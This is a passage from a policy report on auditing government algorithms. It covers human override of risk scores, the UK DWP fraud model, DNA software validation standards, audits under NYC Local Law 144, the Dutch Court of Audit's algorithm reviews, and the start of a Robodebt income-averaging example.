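- **The auditor's own method.** Galdón-Clavell used a method and a list of risks developed by Eticas, the auditor's own organization. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with help from independent evaluators, a service that Eticas could presumably provide. An EU research project funded the work and restricted it to bias.

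The audit compares one overall hiring figure with many detailed ones. It is evidence that the final total can hide problems earlier in the process, wherever they come from. It doesn't quite support Galdón-Clavell's claim that an audit of the model's outputs would have found this system fair, because nobody was able to test the model, and a simple count of everyone shortlisted in 2017 would have revealed a gap between men and women.

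### What staff do with a score

When critics worry about a tool, agencies often reply that a person makes the final decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the checking they require. Green concludes that the policies make faulty tools seem acceptable without fixing them and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm.

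If Green is right that reviewers rarely catch errors, an auditor might learn most of what matters by testing the tool, because staff would pass its mistakes on. But the auditor would learn only part of what happens to people if staff often override the tool.

Experiments on hiring mostly support Green. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models. Without AI, or with an unbiased model, participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The trade publication HR Dive reported that participants still followed a severely biased model's suggestions about 90% of the time.

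Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment for the European Commission, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was discriminatory. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that replacing the biased AI with a fair one reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected their decisions. An audit of the fair AI would not have found those prejudices.

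Real judges, however, often override risk scores, according to the studies of criminal courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed in *Man and Machine*. The studies, most of them from the United States, show little sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first randomized trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. They made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges who did not see the recommendations.

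*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts that risk scores in Virginia influenced sentences for serious crimes, but that judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores and used the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that when judges departed from the tool's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. A test of the score alone could not detect a racial gap that judges create by overriding it.

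Overrides can also improve decisions. In a study of 62 judges, some predicted pretrial misconduct better than the algorithm did. These judges were less likely than the others to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of misconduct.

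The experiments and the court studies may disagree because the people and the stakes were different. Judges are used to defending their own decisions, while participants in an experiment have little reason to resist advice about imaginary applicants. None of these studies tested benefits caseworkers with long queues of claims, so an auditor can't assume they will behave like either group.

Staff decisions can also depend on conditions unrelated to the person being assessed. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies caseworkers in St. Louis who placed homeless households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which is more stable but scarce. The records date from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers relied on their own judgment rather than a scoring tool. The researchers therefore trained a simple model on 34 household characteristics to estimate the caseworkers'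 usual rule, then counted departures from it.

When the usual rule favored transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter instead if more people had recently left transitional housing. The odds were 19% lower for every 4.4 additional exits in the previous week. The odds that caseworkers would deviate from the rule in either direction were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, after adjusting for holidays and season. Some of these deviations may have been reasonable, because households that had waited all weekend may have been in worse shape. Others may only look like deviations because the researchers estimated the rule incorrectly. But if an agency introduced a scoring tool in a service like this, testing the scores would not show how much a household's placement depended on the number of free rooms.

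Employees can also work around a tool without openly overriding it. An analyst in Barcelona who disliked a set of search results could change the keywords until the platform returned different people. Because the agency kept no record of keywords, the audit could not show whether this happened.

To detect these patterns, an auditor would need to know what the tool recommended in each case, what the employee decided and the reason for any difference. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) similarly argues that audits of government fraud detection should examine how people use a score as well as whether the model is accurate.

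### When the tool has the wrong goal

Even an audit of the whole process could approve an efficient system that serves an unjust or unlawful purpose. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) illustrates this with an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. In 2019, researchers calculated that using a closer measure of medical need would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it.

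A policy can also create a gap between groups when the scores contain no bias at all. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, modeled an agency that sorts people into categories and serves the highest-priority category first. The agency continues down the list until it runs out of places. In the category where that happens, everyone has the same chance. A group's overall chance of getting a place depends on how its members are spread across the categories:

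Group's chance = sum over all categories of (share of the group in the category × chance in that category)

If half of a group is in a category where everyone gets a place and the other half is in one where the chance is 20%, the group's overall chance is 60%.

Moon and Guha applied this to data on people in a large North American city's shelters in October 2024. They imagined that the city gave permanent housing to families before single adults and had enough for 5% of the people in shelters. About 5.5% of refugees would get housing, compared with 4.4% of other people. The rule treats all families alike, but refugees are more likely to get housing because a larger share of them are in families.

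The difference is only about one percentage point, but refugees' chances are 26% higher. If the city instead reserved 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults, refugees' chances would be only 13% higher. The disparate impact ratio is about 0.79 under the first policy and 0.88 under the second, so only the first would fall below the 0.80 benchmark. The low ratio comes from how the city divides the housing, so an auditor would be wrong to blame the software.

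The amount of housing matters as well. Suppose one group has a 40% chance of getting a place and another has a 1% chance, so the first group's chance is 40 times as high. If a slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each, the first group's chance is only about 20 times as high, although the gap is still 39 points. An audit's result could therefore change from year to year with the budget, even if the tool and the policy stayed the same.

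Moon and Guha's model is deliberately simple. It covers a single round of decisions, the 70% and 30% shares are arbitrary, and staff have no discretion. The gap it produces may be justified, because families may need housing more urgently, and a lottery that gave everyone the same chance would ignore that need. Moon and Guha accept that ranking people may be unavoidable when some have much greater needs than others.

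Whether families should come first is a political question, and an auditor has no obvious authority to overrule elected officials on it. An auditor can check whether a purpose is lawful by comparing it with the law, but testing the system's accuracy won't answer either question. For example, better predictions would not have settled the privacy question about the welfare fraud system SyRI. Galdón-Clavell notes that a Dutch court found SyRI unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

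Between these cases, an auditor can still check a lot without taking a political side. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to identify who chose the system's objective, what alternatives they considered, and why they thought the chosen measure represented the real goal. An auditor of the health care algorithm could have asked why the designers used cost to represent need, without having to decide how much care anyone deserved. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm and get public approval before adopting it.

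### The case for narrow audits

One advantage of testing the tool alone is that it should usually cost less than auditing the whole process, because the auditor needs only suitable test cases, the tool's outputs and information about which groups people belong to. The Barcelona audit depended on five years of records, the agency's cooperation and research funding. An agency with a small budget might afford to test its software every year but to run a study like the Barcelona audit only once.

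A narrow test is also easy to repeat. If the agency runs the same cases through the tool after each update, any difference in the results must come from the tool rather than from new applicants or staff. In Barcelona, where the tool, the applicants and the staff could all change at once, nobody could explain why the gap between men and women had narrowed.

Standard tests also make it easier to compare products. Researchers often rate a risk assessment tool by the probability that it gives a higher score to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who doesn't. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six tools used before trial were rated between 0.64 and 0.73 in one review. Larger studies of sentencing tools found ratings between 0.57 and 0.75. An official can therefore tell that a vendor who promises near-perfect predictions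 is probably exaggerating. The comparison is still rough, because researchers tested the tools on different populations, and few studies checked whether people with a predicted risk of 10% actually reoffended about 10% of the time.

Narrow tests can find serious faults, too. Researchers compared patients' scores from the health care algorithm with their actual health, which revealed the problem and pointed to a better measure without anyone having to watch doctors at work. In Barcelona, an auditor with access to TalentClue could have submitted pairs of profiles that were identical except for the candidate's sex. If the platform ranked the women lower, the auditor would know that at least part of the problem was in the software, which no one could establish from 497,000 records of the whole process.

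The risk is that an agency will present a good audit result for the tool as a good result for everyone the tool affects. That may be nearly true when software applies a clear legal rule and its decisions take effect without further review. It is much less likely at a service like Barcelona's, where an analyst chooses the search terms before the software runs and then decides which results to use.

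## Against what standard are government algorithms audited?

Even with complete records, an auditor needs to know what counts as a bad result, and most laws don't specify it. An auditor could test whether a system is accurate, treats groups equally, complies with the law, gives value for money or follows a sound procedure. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### One benefits model, five standards

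The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the country's main working-age benefit. In the year to March 2025, the department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth £0.8 billion. The model flags some requests as high risk, and an employee then decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is the department's own assessment of the model's fairness, not an independent audit, but it is detailed enough to show how the standards differ.

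| Standard | Question | What DWP reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Does the model find fraud better than random checks would? | Yes, about three times better |
| Equal treatment | Does it work equally well for different groups? | No, it works less well for some age groups |
| Legality | Does its use comply with equality law and public law? | DWP considers it "reasonable and proportionate" |
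| Value for money | Are the savings worth the cost? | The savings are measurable |
| Sound procedure | Did the agency test the model and supervise its use? | DWP tests fairness regularly, and a person makes every decision to refuse payment |

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag payment requests. It counts a flag as correct if an employee then refuses the payment, so it measures the model's accuracy against its own staff's decisions. To reduce the risk that staff will simply agree with the model, DWP sends them a mix of flagged and randomly chosen requests without telling them which are which.

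To test equal treatment, DWP compared how often the model flagged each group and how often those flags were correct. The model flagged people under 35 more often than people aged 35 to 44, and its flags for the younger group were more often correct. DWP considers this a good result. But the model also flagged some other age groups more often, and those flags were less often correct.

The result for nationality depends on which test of equal treatment the auditor chooses. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but the flags were equally likely to be correct. Suppose it flags 20 of every 100 non-UK claimants and 10 of every 100 UK claimants, and half the flags in each group are correct. The model passes a common test that compares how often flags are correct. But it fails a test that compares the burden on honest claimants, because 10 of every 100 non-UK claimants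 are honest people who face an extra check, compared with 5 of every 100 UK claimants.

DWP concluded there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and decided to keep using the model but retrain it. It could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered its equality questions. An internal analysis from February 2024 had found significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

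The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, later applied another test to the model. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 without taking action. The IMA explains in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified information from DWP had assured it that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. This is compatible with DWP's figures, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreigners more often if it uses other details that differ between the groups.

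None of this settles whether the model is lawful. The barristers' magazine Counsel notes that a biased system could lead to a discrimination claim under the Equality Act or the European Convention on Human Rights, and that a decision could be unlawful if it rests on an irrational consideration. The model's value for money is also uncertain. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, which makes it hard to know how much fraud remains for the model to prevent.

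### A written standard for DNA software

US crime laboratories have a written standard for auditing one kind of software. When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst may be unable to tell whose it is. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

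A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not, which is different from the suspect being 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute. Before running the software, the analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

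STRmix is one of the two leading programs. Its makers said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had contributed to more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, partly to find out which kinds of samples it can handle. The software might be reliable for two-person mixtures but not for five-person ones. Judges can use the results to decide whether a jury should see the evidence. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated.

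In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. A laboratory must "address" the software's accuracy, its sensitivity (how well it includes people who contributed), its specificity (how well it excludes people who did not) and its precision (how much the ratio varies when the laboratory repeats the same analysis). It must also evaluate the analyst's inputs, use samples like those in its casework and record its tests.

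*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard with five laboratory reports on STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. The researchers call these tests audits, although a laboratory that tests its own tool is not independent in the usual sense. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, read each requirement as permissively as possible and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports could count as compliant. The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's purpose, which they inferred from its text and an accompanying factsheet.

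| Purpose of the standard | What its wording requires | What laboratories did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the software as analysts use it | Evaluate the analyst's inputs | Palm Beach and Maryland tested sensitivity and specificity using the true number of contributors, not analysts' estimates |
| Judge results against limits set in advance | "Address" accuracy and three other measures | Maryland described false negative rates of up to 16% as expected, without having defined an acceptable rate |
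| Use enough samples | Perform "sufficient" studies | To test precision, Maryland used one four-person mixture, while New York used eight samples in 2021 |
| Set limits on the software's use | No explicit requirement to state limits | No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample |

Using the true number of contributors makes the test much easier than casework, where nobody knows that number. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software wrongly excluded some true contributors from such mixtures. According to the report, a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and rerun the software, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts do this.

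The standard allows these gaps by separating requirements that belong together. A laboratory can comply by measuring the software's errors in one experiment and changing the analyst's inputs in another, without measuring how wrong inputs affect the errors. The standard is also unclear about who must do the work. In Colorado, the software's developer submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's tests.

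Jin and colleagues provide better evidence of what the standard allows than of what laboratories do to comply with it. They found only five reports in the public repository they searched, though about 100 should exist. Of these, only the Maryland report claims to follow ASB 018, and three of the others predate it. An official assessor might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers, who accepted two samples as potentially "sufficient". Two of the five researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence. The researchers did not test STRmix itself, so their study isn't evidence that STRmix's results are usually wrong.

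But if laboratories could meet the standard with reports on tests they had finished before it existed, the standard did not require them to improve. A claim of compliance can still help prosecutors. In *U.S. v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including those from the academy's board, and counted this in favor of admitting the evidence.

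### A hiring law with a fixed ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 is much more specific about what to measure. It covers the tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, not the systems that agencies use for decisions about benefits or policing, but it is the best-documented law that requires algorithm audits.

Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

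A fixed measure can also miss what matters to applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's rate is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 50 top scorers and 45 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18. Of the 386 ratios in those audits, only nine were below 0.80.

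Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, an uncertainty they call "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

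The published ratios probably make hiring tools look better than they are. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue them for discrimination.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. The earlier study found fewer low ratios, but the two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.80.

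Missing data made even good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.80 if all of these applicants belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated. If these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios could fall below 0.80.

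Some audits also measured very little, including one that used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. More than half of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. Auditors disagreed about which groups to include, so even a simple ratio left room for interpretation.

Groves (2024) interviewed auditors and other experts about the law for *Code & conduct*. Many auditors struggled to get demographic data from employers or vendors. One described a company that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed half were women. Some companies argued that they could not be biased because they did not collect such data. Interviewees also said employers could avoid the law by pointing out that a person always makes the final decision. But some praised the law for giving every auditor the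 same test, and auditors reported that it had led some companies to adopt other responsible AI practices.

The city did little to check the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. That department found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic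 and hiring tools affect employees.

### Is a weak audit worse than none?

Critics of audit-washing argue that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit. The German Marshall Fund warns that a poor audit is meaningless at best, and at worst deflects attention from harm or excuses it. A weak audit is worse than none only if someone trusts it and checks less as a result. For example, a judge might ask fewer questions about a DNA result, or an agency might buy a tool without testing it.

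There is some evidence that companies encourage this kind of trust. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The *Anderson* ruling shows that a claim of compliance can influence a court, though the judge might have admitted the evidence anyway.

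Weak audits can also have useful effects. Even without enforcement, Local Law 144 led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the tools were fairer than the tools. Publication also gives critics evidence. Jin and colleagues could find the gaps in the STRmix tests only because laboratories had released their reports, and DWP's assessment contains figures that cast doubt on its own reassuring conclusion.

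The claim is therefore too broad. A weak audit that publishes its methods and numbers is probably better than none, because outsiders can challenge it. A certificate that reports only a pass is more likely to do harm, especially if a court or buyer accepts it in place of a better check. None of these studies compares similar systems with and without audits, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

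### Fixed tests or professional judgment?

One way to prevent weak audits is to give every auditor the same detailed test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" modeled on financial auditing. An accredited, independent auditor checks a system against public criteria, each specific enough for a clear yes or no, and publishes at least part of the result. The auditor can test the system directly or check evidence from tests the organization ran. Lam and colleagues favor the second method because it costs less and keeps auditors from judging their own work, though they accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Several of them work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits.

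Fixed criteria make results easier to compare. If every laboratory had to test STRmix on the same set of five-person mixtures, a court could see which laboratories made more errors. Fixed criteria also prevent an agency or vendor from negotiating an easier test with each auditor, though it can still lobby the people who write the test. Groves found that lobbying by large employers and vendors helped narrow Local Law 144 and move its duties from the companies that build hiring tools to the employers that use them.

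A fixed test can also be wrong for a particular system. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which examines a system used by the Dutch student finance agency, lists uncertainty about the right fairness measure among the obstacles that auditors often face. Hiring and fraud detection, for instance, may need different measures. Being selected for a job is something applicants want, but being selected by a fraud model puts people under suspicion, so wrongly flagging honest people matters more. An expert can adapt the test to the system, but an agency can also look for an expert who will choose a lenient test.

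Even detailed rules leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that Local Law 144's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

As a compromise, Jin and colleagues suggest that a standard could require each laboratory to state in advance which samples it plans to analyze and what results would be unacceptable, without setting the same error rate for every laboratory. This would preserve some flexibility while making it harder for a laboratory to describe whatever result it gets as "expected". They also recommend involving people who don't use the standard, such as defense lawyers, who have more reason than laboratories to demand strict tests.

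DWP already does part of this by calling a disparity "notable" when one group's rate is less than 0.80 or more than 1.25 times the comparison group's. But in its public record for the model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says only that it retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment "identifies statistical disparities". The record would be more useful to an auditor if it specified the size of disparity at which DWP retrains the model and the size at which DWP stops using it.

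As of December 2026, governments have no common test for their own systems. The US federal memorandum and Canada's directive require testing or assessment but set no numerical pass mark for accuracy or equal treatment. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits but relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Some national auditors, including the Dutch one, have written their own criteria.

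The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally recognized, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. These requirements don't apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, so it is too early to judge how well they work. But if the standards only require providers to "address" accuracy, as ASB 018 does, a provider could benefit from that presumption without stating how many errors would be too many.

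## Who is able and independent enough to audit the state?

A strict standard achieves little if the auditor can't see the system, doesn't understand it or depends on the agency for work. At least six kinds of auditor have examined or could examine government systems, and each has a different weakness.

| Auditor | Legal power | Independence | Technical skill | Who chooses the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
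| The agency itself | Already has most records, except those a vendor keeps | Low, because staff judge their own managers' project | Knows the system but may never have tested it for bias | The agency |
| A hired firm | Only what its contract allows | Limited, because the client pays and sets the questions | Varies widely | The client |
| An inspector general | A legal right to the agency's records | Separate from program managers but part of the same agency | Varies | Usually the inspector general |
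| A supreme audit institution | A legal right to records across government, but usually no power to order changes | High | Strong in finance and IT, newer to machine learning | The institution, sometimes at parliament's request |
| A regulator or ombudsman | Regulators can often impose penalties; ombudsmen usually only recommend | Usually high | Often more legal than technical | Often whoever complains |
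| Researchers and journalists | Public records requests and lawsuits | High | Sometimes very strong | Themselves, if they can get the data |

A legal right to records doesn't guarantee that an auditor gets them, as GAO's dispute with agencies over DOGE showed. Outsiders without such a right may need to be very persistent. Lighthouse Reports, for example, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code for the system Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients.

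A regulator can reach a firmer verdict than most auditors, but only on compliance with the law it enforces. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the national benefits office had acted unlawfully by using nationality in a risk model, and called this discriminatory. The authority would have had much less basis in privacy law for judging whether the model found mistakes efficiently.

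### Why agencies usually assess themselves

The US federal memorandum, Canada's directive and the EU's fundamental rights assessment all assign the first assessment to the body that uses the system. One reason is the number of systems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact. An outside office auditing 90 systems a year would need about five years to examine each high-impact use once, and many systems would have changed by then.

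Self-assessment also gives the work to the people who already have the records and are legally responsible for the decisions. When members of the Dutch lower house asked the state secretary for digitalization to report on how well agencies' algorithms performed, she replied that this was a matter for the minister in charge of each agency (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

Lawmakers who preferred outside audits would also have to define who counts as an auditor. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, found that algorithm audits lacked specific rules and standards outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation. Anyone could enter the market without proof of quality.

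These are good reasons to make agencies assess their systems first, but they don't show that self-assessment is enough. An agency can honestly report that it knows of no bias in a system if it has never tested for it.

### How the Dutch auditors examined nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, has done some of the most thorough work on government algorithms. It already audited every ministry each year, so it started with access and working relationships. In January 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues explain in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that they combined existing rules on privacy, IT security and ethics, and met with officials, academics and other auditors to agree on what terms such as "bias" and "black box" meant. They then tried the framework on three algorithms.

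The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, and addresses ethics in all four. It pairs each risk with a question. For example, an agency can't control an algorithm that nobody monitors, so the auditor asks whether staff check its performance regularly. The sections on governance, models and privacy alone contain 47 such questions.

In 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms and published a summary in English, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), and a fuller report in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The auditors started with their own earlier list of algorithms and added others from research, press reports and colleagues who audited the ministries. From these they chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that they thought agencies were most likely to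 be misusing. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology.

The audit covered only algorithms in use. This excluded the benefits office's risk model, which the government had stopped using in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law. An audit limited to current systems can prevent future harm, but it does nothing for people already harmed by an abandoned system.

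For each risk, the auditors asked the agency to explain its safeguards and supply documents as evidence. They rated each safeguard effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a safeguard was ineffective, they rated the remaining risk high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. The agency could then respond and send more documents before the auditors settled their verdict. At least two people assessed each algorithm, and the whole team compared the results for consistency. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

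Three of the nine passed.

| Agency | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | None serious |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Passed | None serious |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they may need to check | Passed | None serious |
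| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of COVID-19 support applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits office | Helps decide who gets housing benefit | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | No clear agreement with the supplier, no privacy assessment |
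| Justice ministry's migration directorate | Searches for foreigners who are already registered | Failed | Outsourced without agreements on who was responsible for what |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |

Six of the nine agencies did not know whether only authorized employees could open or change the algorithm and its data. This was the most common fault, and it had little to do with AI. Someone without authority could have altered a rule that decided people's benefits without the agency noticing. The Court had been finding similar weaknesses in government IT for years.

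Most of the agencies did not check for bias, and some had no staff who knew how. Some agencies assumed that a system was working correctly because it had produced no error messages. The enterprise agency used past experience to improve its model but had not analyzed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted them, so nobody could tell whether it was making the right decisions.

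The passport photo algorithm was the hardest to check. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management, and did not know which features of a photograph the software used. If the software rejected photographs of people of one nationality more often, the office might never have found out. For the other systems, the auditors could see the models and explain in outline how they worked.

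The audit is strong evidence that an outside office can examine very different systems with one set of questions, but weaker evidence about how those systems treated people, because the auditors judged safeguards from documents, interviews and what staff showed them. For example, they established that the police did not check for bias, but not whether the predictions were biased. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and neither of the two complex ones passed. The Court warns that it deliberately chose risky systems, so the results do not imply that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are faulty.

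### What the Dutch agencies did next

Before the Court published its findings, the state secretary for digitalization asked the information and privacy officers in the departments concerned whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms during repairs. They said it was, and she accepted their answer. Officials inside government therefore decided that systems an independent audit had found faulty could stay in use.

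The police and the migration directorate disputed parts of the audit, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called their responses particularly worrying. In October 2022 the government told parliament that the police had taken steps against most of the risks but had not recorded them well enough. This objection is reasonable, because an audit based on documents can penalize poor records more than poor practice. But the auditors couldn't give the police credit for steps they couldn't verify. By that month the police were reviewing every point in the audit. The migration directorate still questioned why the Court considered a simple search tool risky, but promised to assess the tool's impact.

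The police kept using their Crime Anticipation System for another three years. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, shows that they phased it out from December 2025 after their own evaluation. In March 2026, the justice minister told parliament that the system no longer met current standards and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth (van Weel, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*). Its exact value to police work had also been unclear. The minister did not mention the Court's audit, which may or may not have influenced the decision.

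The Court has examined AI in its yearly audits since 2022. Two of its staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, report in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* that these audits have led organizations to make privacy a higher priority and greatly improve their documentation. However, they are describing the effects of their own office's work, and in 2024 agencies had still not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems the Court counted.

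### A shared catalogue for five audit offices

Other national auditors can borrow much of this method. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom jointly published *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). The German office's page *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first internationally agreed white paper of its kind. The paper catalogues risks, suggests audit topics and ways to test them, and includes a spreadsheet that guides auditors through the work. The latest revision listed in the Norwegian office's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* dates from 2023.

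The catalogue covers only machine learning, while the Dutch framework also covers simpler systems. An auditor who relied on the catalogue alone would have little guidance for a benefits formula that officials wrote by hand. Seven of the nine algorithms in the Dutch audit were technically simple, and four of those seven failed.

### How Robodebt averaged people's incomes

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt shows that an independent body with legal powers can examine a system and still fail to stop it. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked:

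1. The department took a person's yearly income from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, the two-week periods for which people reported their earnings.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not underreported their income.
5. If the person could not, it demanded some of the benefit back.

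Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000 in total. She then lost her job and received benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income.

Averaged income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 per fortnight

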